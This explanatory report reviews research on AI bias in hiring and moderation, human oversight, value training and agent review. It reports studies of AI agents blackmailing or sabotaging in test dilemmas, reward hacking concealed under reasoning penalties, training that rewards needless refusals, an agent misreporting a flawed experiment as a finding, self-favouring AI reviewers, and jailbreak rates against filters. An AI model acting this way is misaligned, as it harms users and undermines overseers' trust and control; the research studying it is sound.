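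Awareness of bias can also lead people to make worse decisions. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly assigned business decision-makers to see different arguments about bias in AI. The participants then played managers deciding whether to adopt AI, first for hiring at a technology company and then for lending.

In one experiment, arguments that algorithmic bias is inescapable led managers to abandon the AI in favour of manual review, even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities and when engineers could feasibly have improved it further. Arguments that compared the AI with existing practice had the opposite effect. A course on AI bias that never mentions the bias of human recruiters could therefore lead an employer to reject the fairer option. Like the test of the ACM code, this experiment measured choices in hypothetical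 cases, not the behaviour of a deployed system.

### Raters and their instructions

Raters' decisions affect a model more directly, because it learns from their labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied labels on tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. A phrase that is friendly among its speakers can look offensive to a rater who doesn't know the dialect. In several widely used collections of labelled tweets, those with features of the dialect were more likely to be labelled toxic. Models trained on these collections learned the association, and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American.

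Sap and colleagues then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge tweets in African American English. They gave one group no extra information, told a second that a tweet was probably in the dialect, and asked a third to consider the author's likely race as well. Raters in the second and third groups were significantly less likely than those in the first to label a tweet offensive.

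Raters saw the information with the tweet, so they didn't have to remember a course they had taken months earlier. However, Sap and colleagues did not train a new model on the new labels, so this part of the research measured only how the raters responded. Labelling fewer tweets as offensive is also not necessarily more accurate, because raters who want to avoid penalising a dialect may excuse real abuse written in it. A company would therefore need to check for missed violations as well as wrongly flagged tweets.

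In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether correcting labels makes the resulting model less biased. They used a language model to rewrite tweets from African American English into mainstream English, then relabeled the original tweets according to how a classifier judged the rewritten versions. A detector trained on the corrected labels associated the dialect less strongly with toxicity. Correcting the labels was more effective than applying technical debiasing methods to a model trained on the old labels. This supports spending money on better labels, but a program made these corrections, and newly trained raters might not do as well.

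Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the design of a labelling task affects the models trained on its labels. They randomly assigned raters to five versions of a task to identify hate speech and offensive language in tweets. In one version, raters made both judgements on the same screen, while other versions separated the judgements or changed their order. They then trained models on the labels from each version. The share of tweets labelled as hateful or offensive varied considerably between versions, and so did the models' predictions and accuracy.

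Kern and colleagues varied the layout of the task, not what raters knew about bias. If the order of two questions can affect a model, a course for raters or the wording of a guideline plausibly can too, but their results don't show that better-informed raters produce a fairer model.

The examples in instructions for crowdworkers can matter as much as the rules. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) examined the instructions behind 14 datasets for testing language understanding. The examples often followed a pattern, which crowdworkers repeated in the items they wrote. Models trained on the data did worse on items that departed from the pattern. The study concerned lopsided data rather than unfairness to a group, but the examples in hate speech guidelines could cause a similar problem. If every example of religious abuse targets Muslims, raters may be slower to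 recognise abuse of Hindus, and a filter trained on their labels may miss more of it.

A company could test a course for raters directly by combining these methods. It would randomly assign half its raters to the course, have both halves label the same posts, and train one filter on each set of labels. It could then compare how often each filter blocks harmless posts in a given dialect and how often each misses real abuse.

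### Supervisors who check an AI's recommendations

Many organisations rely on a person to catch an AI's mistakes before they affect anyone. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment and lending. Such oversight is meant to change the final decision, even if the model stays the same.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct racial bias in a tool that recommends job applicants. They analysed 1,526 screening tasks by 528 people in the United States. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group, and these four were similarly qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, so anyone paying attention had to pick more candidates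 from one racial group than from the other.

Each participant first chose without AI, then saw recommendations from simulated tools with different levels of bias. To make the moderate bias realistic, the researchers based it on how three real language models ranked CVs. They also tested the same degree of bias in the other direction. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

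| Tool | Recommendations that favoured white candidates | Estimated chance that participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without AI, participants treated the groups almost equally. With a moderately biased tool, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. With a severely biased tool, their choices moved only about a fifth of the way from the tool's recommendations back to what they chose without AI. Human review was therefore least effective against moderate bias, the level the researchers had found in real models. The results for low-status jobs were similar, with participants closely following the tool whichever group it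 favored.

Following the tool was defensible in any single task. The candidates were about equally qualified, so a participant lost nothing by using the recommendation to decide between them. A single shortlist also provides almost no evidence of bias, since a fair tool will sometimes recommend two white candidates. A reviewer would need to compare roughly 30 shortlists to reliably detect bias in a tool that favours white candidates 74 per cent of the time. Participants in this experiment saw three sets of recommendations, each from a tool with a different level of bias.

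Scepticism about the tool protected participants only partly. When the tool was severely biased against white candidates, participants who thought its recommendations were poor were still about 45 per cent less likely to favour those candidates for high-status jobs. Hiring experience and familiarity with AI in recruitment did not clearly affect how people responded, but the researchers treated these analyses as exploratory.

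Wilson and colleagues also tested the effect of taking an implicit association test, which employers often use in courses on unconscious bias. Half the participants took a test about race and status before screening the CVs, and the others took it afterwards. Taking the test first appeared to increase the selection of candidates who went against racial stereotypes, such as Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, by about 13 per cent.

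That result is tentative. Task order had a significant effect that depended on the job's status, but no direct comparison between the two orders was significant. Choosing more Black candidates also would not necessarily make reviewers better at spotting a biased tool. It would partly offset a tool that favoured white candidates, but would add to the bias of one that favoured Black candidates.

Wilson and colleagues recruited participants online and paid each $8.65 for about 25 minutes. For a European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who make these decisions for a living (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants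 were real people who had earlier done sums for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done more sums or repaid more.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used applicants' gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

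Despite the warning, professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women over men. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The fair AI didn't remove bias by nationality. Professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with either AI as without one, so the fair AI didn't stop them from acting on their prejudices.

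These professionals followed the AI's ratings much less often than the participants in the CV study did. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They might have relied on the AI less because they could also compare the applicants' education, income and interview scores. Although they often disagreed with the AI, its bias still affected the results. A company that takes a high override rate as proof of effective oversight could easily miss this.

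In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants generally said they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They also said they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well, which makes it hard to improve. Thirteen volunteers can't represent the whole profession, but their comments suggest that staff need much more than an instruction to "use their judgement".

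Both experiments kept the AI's behaviour fixed and measured the person's decision. The results still matter to applicants, who are affected by the final choice whether the bias comes from a person or a program. They also suggest that changing the tool can reduce bias more than asking someone to oversee it. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions, whereas human review of the generic AI did not prevent that bias.

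*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, published by Brookings and written by the researchers who ran the CV study, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are insufficient. One defence of such rules is that a person can notice facts that the tool lacks, such as the reason for a career gap, and can explain the decision to the applicant. Neither experiment tested these benefits, so the evidence is only against relying on individual reviewers to detect a statistical bias.

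Reviewers might do better if they could see the pattern across many decisions. In their full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions, giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, and letting them justify overrides. Their experiment didn't test any of these recommendations. The recommendations resemble the pay review at the company Castilla studied, where managers saw figures for whole groups of employees and a committee could change individual awards.

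Monitoring would also matter if an employer later retrained the tool on its reviewers' choices. Reviewers who had mostly copied a biased tool would give it new examples of the same bias, recorded as human judgement.

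## Tests of written rules and value training on models

For a model, the equivalent of a staff course is either a written rule in its prompt or further training on the rule. A rule in the prompt resembles the short video that managers watched just before they shortlisted applicants, because the model receives it at the time of the decision. Whoever writes the system prompt can add the rule within minutes, but the rest of the prompt can weaken its effect. Training takes longer and usually only the developer can do it, but it can affect the model's behaviour even when the prompt doesn't mention the rule.

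### Anti-bias instructions

In early tests on simple tasks, instructions worked well at reducing discrimination. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, used short scenarios, such as a hiring or credit decision, and varied the person's demographic details. They then added sentences to the end of the prompt. Some told the model that it was "really important" not to discriminate, with up to four repetitions of "really". Others told it that discrimination was illegal, or that the demographic details were a technical quirk it should ignore.

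Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether written anti-bias instructions still work when the prompt looks more like a real job vacancy. They took 111 information technology CVs and gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman. Eight models released in 2024 and 2025 then decided whether to interview each candidate.

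Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. One was a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another was Tamkin and colleagues' stern warning against discriminating for or against disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the last set out principles of fair hiring in three paragraphs.

To make the task more realistic, Karvonen and Marks added the company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its public careers page. In some prompts they also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The table shows the average racial gap across the four instructions.

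| What the prompt contained | Gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates |
|---|---|
| Basic task | About 2 points or less |
| Details about Meta, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 11 points in Mistral Small |
| Details about Meta, brief reasoning before the answer | No measurable gap in the three commercial models |
| Details about Meta, brief reasoning, top 10 per cent only | The gap returned |

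The largest average gap in the study was 12 points, and individual combinations of model, context and instruction produced gaps of up to 15 points. Gaps this large could matter legally. If a tool interviews 45 per cent of Black applicants and 34 per cent of equally qualified white applicants, the white applicants' impact ratio is 0.76, which is below four-fifths.

Whenever the added details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that diversity language on Meta's careers page had interacted with the anti-bias instructions, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted that language.

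Karvonen and Marks found that Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams" because her government experience was transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly because his experience was mainly in government. Anyone who checked the models' written reasoning would have missed the problem, since neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender.

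Because every prompt carried an instruction, the experiment can't show how large the gaps would have been without one. The instructions may have reduced a larger gap or pushed the models too far in favour of the groups they were meant to protect. The prompts also left out the detailed job descriptions that a real screening tool would normally receive. The study shows that an instruction that passes a simple test can fail when an employer adds ordinary information about itself.

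### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks compared the instructions with a direct change to the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can often find a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept such as race. If every CV has the same position along that direction, the model has less information about race to use in its decision.

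The method has four steps, which Karvonen and Marks applied separately to each layer. For race, they are:

1. Run the model on texts that signal a white person and on matching texts that signal a Black person. Average the activations for each set to get r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number by its standard deviation, σ, so that the most variable numbers don't dominate. A tiny constant, ε, prevents division by zero. Scaling the result to length one gives the race direction, u:

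   d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε), and u = d / |d|

3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along that direction:

   b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

4. Whenever the model processes new text, move each activation, v, to the midpoint:

   v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The product v · u is the activation's position along the race direction, so the part in brackets is its distance from the midpoint. Suppose the average position is 3 for white candidates and 1 for Black candidates, so the midpoint is 2. An activation at 2.8 moves back by 0.8, and one at 1.1 moves forward by 0.9. Both end up at 2, and the information in directions at right angles to u does not change. Karvonen and Marks made the same correction for gender.

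The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below one point. It also worked on real CVs, although the researchers had found the directions using Tamkin and colleagues' artificial scenarios. It reduced a racial gap that appeared when they removed the names and added membership of an alumni network at a historically Black or mostly white college.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. It also changed how many candidates the models accepted. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 54 to 67 per cent, while Mistral Small's fell from 40 to 33 per cent. An employer would therefore need to check whether the tool still advanced a suitable number of people. Success may depend on the details of the method. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, removed only about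 half the bias and transferred poorly between prompt formats.

The main practical obstacle is access to the model's weights. Karvonen and Marks edited only models whose weights are public, so an employer that rents a hiring tool would usually need the vendor to make the edit.

### Tests on newer models

The closest tests on models from 2026 did not use anti-bias instructions, so they can show whether the gaps persist but not whether instructions now remove them.

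Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced white candidates 2.1 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white candidates. Nine favoured Black candidates by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results could be due to chance, given the number of tests. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

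These results suggest that anti-bias instructions weren't the only reason the models in Karvonen and Marks' study favoured Black candidates. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal since 2023 to changes in how developers train models. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The gaps they found were also much smaller than the largest ones in Karvonen and Marks' study. Their prompts gave little information about the employer and no anti-bias instruction, and either difference could explain this. Researchers could separate the two by running current models with and without company details, and with and without an instruction.

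An employer that tests an instruction only on interview decisions could also miss a gap in pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. In every model, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent. Part of this gap came from adjectives the researchers had added to reflect how people often describe men and women, such as "decisive" and "empathetic".

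Bias can also disadvantage the groups that anti-bias rules usually protect. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs written for Singapore. The models could infer ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies. They favoured CVs with cues associated with Chinese or Caucasian men over those with cues associated with Malay or Indian women. Asking the models for a rationale did not reliably reduce the bias, and increased it in some models.

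### Stereotypes in indirect tests

Staff courses changed what people said about bias more than how they behaved, and something similar may happen with models. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the implicit association test for models. The model matches two names, such as John and Sara, with words from a list that might include "professional" and "kitchen". Models that passed direct tests of bias still made racist and sexist associations. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same pattern in ChatGPT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

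How much these associations matter is debatable. A model that matches Sara with "kitchen" may be reproducing a pattern in its training text, and that pattern need not affect a hiring decision. Karvonen and Marks aimed to change the models' decisions without removing all such associations. But Bai and colleagues also found stereotyped choices when models compared two candidates. A company that uses a hiring tool can learn more from a paired test of the tool's decisions than from asking the model for its views or testing its word associations.

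A model can sometimes recognise these associations as biased after it has made them. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), a follow-up prompt led ChatGPT to point out the bias in its own answers. This is one reason to try using a second model to review the first model's answers. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning before answering reduced only some implicit biases.

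### How a written policy becomes training

For a model to follow a published policy, its developer first has to turn the text into training data, a reward signal or both.

Suppose the policy allows reclaimed slurs in friendly conversation but forbids them as insults. The developer can create training data by having a model write thousands of user messages that test the rule, draft a reply to each one, then check each draft against the policy and rewrite it. Training on the rewritten replies makes the model more likely to respond similarly. The developer can create a reward signal by having people or another model score replies against the policy. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more common.

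The weight given to each kind of mistake strongly affects the result. Suppose a helpful answer earns 0.9 points and a refusal earns 0.2. Suppose also that, on a harmless but sensitive question, the grader wrongly marks the helpful answer as a violation one time in ten and deducts w points. Answering then earns 0.9 − 0.1w points on average. If w is above 7, refusing earns more, so training teaches the model to refuse a question it should answer.

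Penalizing the wrong thing can also teach a model to conceal what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty on the model's written reasoning cut hacking-related terms by 61 per cent. But signs of reward hacking, or scoring well through shortcuts, rose by 26 per cent in the model's solutions.

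Some developers train models on a constitution, a document that describes how the model should behave and why. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document crucial to training but acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it.

The content of a constitution can affect measured bias. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on a constitution written by Anthropic. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social dimensions, such as age and religion, and performed about as well on language and maths. The experiment links a public consultation to a change in a model's outputs, but the two constitutions differed in many ways, so the result can't show which principles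 helped. The bias test used multiple-choice questions, and the improvement might not carry over to decisions about job applicants.

### Harmful content and wrongful refusals

A company can also use a written policy to train a separate filter. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules about which content on chemical weapons to allow and which to block. A language model generated examples of both, and the researchers used them to train filters that check users' messages and the model's replies. They then tried 10,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and 86 per cent succeeded without the filters, compared with 4.4 per cent with them.

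On a sample of real traffic, the share of refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance. If the increase was real, a service with ten million conversations a day would refuse about 38,000 more of them, and most of those refused would probably be harmless because few people ask about chemical weapons. A filter for hate speech might make more mistakes, since its rules depend more on context.

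Training the model can also make jailbreaks less effective. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods for ten known problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced each problem, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not trained against, to longer conversations and to larger models. They also worked better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents largely preserved the models' general capability, but the models could still wrongly refuse requests more often, because that need not lower a capability score such as maths.

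### How far the training carries over

A developer can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so the value of training depends on how well it carries over to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The tests show how the choice of training data affects behaviour in unfamiliar situations, though they don't measure bias or hate speech. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training.

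| Training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

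The examples with ethical reasons came from a model with extra instructions to think about honesty, rules and human oversight. The researchers removed these instructions before training, so the new model learned to reason this way without them.

The advice data was the most efficient, even though it resembled the test least. To create it, a model wrote realistic requests for advice, drafted answers, then rewrote each answer to follow the relevant part of Claude's constitution. Without that rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. Having the model revise its answers against the constitution therefore made much more difference than giving it good questions.

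Training on near copies of a test can make the score misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in tests after training on similar dilemmas, but it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training. Similarly, a developer could train a hiring model on its own paired test and get an excellent score without making the model much fairer to real applicants.

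Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can change what a model learns from later training. They trained two models on documents about different policies, then on identical examples of good behaviour, and the models adopted different values.

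Researchers at OpenAI had less success in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). They trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training. The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions that closely resembled them, but neither set made a consistent difference in more realistic conversations and agent tasks. In some tests, the model trained on the documents about bad behavior behaved better.

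The two companies' results conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI's model trained on good examples did better than the one trained on bad examples on only a few tests, but one of these was a blackmail test, and blackmail was also one of Anthropic's main tests. Anthropic's documents explained the values of a particular AI character, while OpenAI used fictional scenarios in which various AIs chose a good or bad action. Explaining the values may work better, but the companies also used different models and later training, so a direct comparison would need to hold those constant.

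Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, is also cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen and colleagues' more encouraging results concern problems that researchers can already measure well. A company therefore has more reason to expect success in reducing a specific, measurable kind of harmful output than in preventing every form of bias with a general document about fairness.

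Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 models misbehaved as agents largely because almost all their safety training had consisted of ordinary chats. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to that training produced a small but significant improvement, even though the model never needed to use the tools. A developer that has tested its content policy only in chat should test it again before using the model to screen applicants or edit another system's prompts.

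## Tests of review and approval steps among AI agents

A company that uses AI agents to edit a chatbot's system prompt or screen job applicants can have them follow the procedures its staff already use. One agent drafts a change, another reviews it, and a person decides the hard cases. But these procedures developed among people, who remember what they have learned, care what colleagues think of them, and can lose their jobs over a serious mistake. An agent usually starts a task with only the text it receives and has no career to protect, so the system needs substitutes for memory and reputation.

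| Procedure | What makes it work among people | What can replace that among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Written operating procedure | Staff remember it and may face discipline for ignoring it | The text in the prompt, and software that blocks the next step until the last one is complete |
| Checklist | It makes up for lapses of memory and attention | Separate questions, each with its own answer and evidence |
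| Second reviewer | Independent judgement and a reputation for catching mistakes | A model that makes different mistakes, or has different information |
| Separate author and approver | The approver has no pride or deadline invested in the work | A fresh conversation and separate permissions |
| Referral to a person | Staff notice their own doubts and don't want the blame for a bad call | Fixed triggers, such as a listed topic or disagreement between models |
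| Log for later audit | Staff expect someone to read it | Automatic records, and a person who changes the system after reading them |

### Written procedures and checklists

An agent can skip a step even when the procedure is in its prompt, especially if the prompt also holds a long conversation and the results of earlier work. Small error rates add up over a long procedure. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it completes 50 steps without a mistake only 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If a program catches nine in ten of those mistakes and makes the agent redo the step, the agent gets 99.9 per cent of steps right and completes 95 per cent of 50-step procedures correctly.

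Ordinary software can also enforce the order of the steps. A program can block the publication of a new system prompt until the test results are on file, regardless of what the agent writes about them. *One Step at a Time* (2026) describes this as trading a model's autonomy for a more predictable process. The agent has less room to respond sensibly to a case that nobody foresaw.

An agent can tick "paired test completed" on a checklist without running the test. A better checklist item would require the agent to submit the file of results, which a program can check.

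*SOP-Bench* (2025) tests whether AI agents follow complex industrial procedures. *CXBench* (2026) tests whether they follow required steps in regulated customer service, where an agent might correctly refund a disputed bank payment but never send the customer a notice that the rules require. Neither benchmark measures bias or harmful content, so an agent could score perfectly while following a hiring procedure that disadvantages women.

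The newest results on long office tasks suggest that agents still need checking. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. These tests measure the quality of the agents' work. This is related to whether they follow a procedure, but it is not the same thing.

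In the earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low limit on response length that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A checklist might have exposed the flaw with a required item such as "How many runs ended without an answer, and why?"

### Why a second reviewer may add little

A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a faulty output with probability m. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability m². If their misses have correlation r, the probability rises by the covariance, which is r times the variance of each reviewer's misses, m(1 − m):

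P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of faults (m = 0.2) and their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), both miss 4 per cent of faults. With r = 0.5, they both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12 per cent. Out of 1,000 faulty replies, a single reviewer would let 200 through. An independent second reviewer would cut that to 40, but one with r = 0.5 would cut it only to 120. If r = 1, the second reviewer catches no faults that the first missed.

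People who review the same document may share blind spots, but they usually have different experience and knowledge. Copies of a model have identical weights, and even models from different companies may have learned from much the same text.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, directly measured the correlation between AI models' errors. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli didn't test models reviewing hate speech or hiring decisions, but if their errors were similarly correlated and two reviewers each missed 20 per cent of faults (m = 0.2), about 10 per cent of faults would get past both.

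A standard formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into an equivalent number of independent votes. For k reviewers with average correlation r, the number is k / (1 + (k − 1)r). Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation can't raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

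The majority vote of all nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. On two further sets of questions, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A company doesn't always know in advance which model is best, so a panel can still protect it from choosing a bad one. People's errors overlap too, though apparently less. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same questions.

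Using a second reviewer from a different company helped only a little. Models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the average for models from different companies. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger group of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time. The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models make the same mistake once both are wrong, so it isn't the r in the formula. More accurate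 models tended to agree more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared a sample of the ratings with their own. Between models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since an odd human score makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

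Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every employer ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Accurate rankings would also leave the weakest applicants without interviews, so these rejections aren't all errors. But an applicant whom one model undervalues may do no better with an employer that uses another. They did not compare groups by race or gender.

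Similarity also affects the marks models give each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which nine models marked answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The markers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67 per cent from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

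Goel and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Newer models have since surpassed the ones both groups studied, so researchers would need to repeat the measurements. All three studies measured accuracy or ratings of quality, so they don't show whether two models tend to overlook the same hate speech or the same discriminatory decision.

Giving AI reviewers different evidence may make them more independent than using models from different companies. For example, one agent could read a hiring tool's explanations while a program calculates the tool's selection rates for men and women. The program can also fail, for instance if the applicants' gender is missing from the data, but a biased explanation that sounds convincing is unlikely to affect its calculation.

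### Approving one's own work

Many organisations do not let employees approve their own work, because people tend to defend what they have made and want to finish on time. An agent has no such motives, but it can still rate its own work too highly.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk. The same work appeared either earlier in the conversation as the model's own output or in a new conversation, presented by a user. Models rated the work as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, hidden instructions led a model to write code with a security flaw, and the model was five times more likely to approve that code when it appeared as its own output.

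The bias also made the ratings worse at distinguishing working code from faulty code. When models rated code in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working solution outscored a randomly chosen faulty one 99 per cent of the time. That fell to 92 per cent when they rated code from their own previous turn, and to 89 per cent when they wrote and rated it in the same turn. Much of the decline came from higher ratings for faulty code, which a reviewer most needs to catch.

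The bias depended on the code's place in the conversation, and telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. A company can therefore get much of the benefit of a separate approver by opening a new conversation. It should also test the approver on work the same model has just produced, because a test on a fixed set of other people's code would largely miss this bias and make the approver look more reliable than it is. Khullar and colleagues measured coding errors, security risks and leaks of confidential documents, but not discrimination.

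A new conversation may not be enough if a model also prefers its own way of writing. This preference is hard to measure because a good model may choose its own answers because they are better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, therefore compared only answers of nearly equal quality, as scored by two other models. Each of 20 models chose between its own answer and another model's, once in each order. The researchers counted how often it picked its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer both times when neither was its own.

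LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer 74 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 43 per cent, a preference of 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others' answers by 23 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers and three showed no clear preference. A company therefore has to test the model it plans to use, because it can't assume that a model will favour its own answers or that a more capable model will be fairer.

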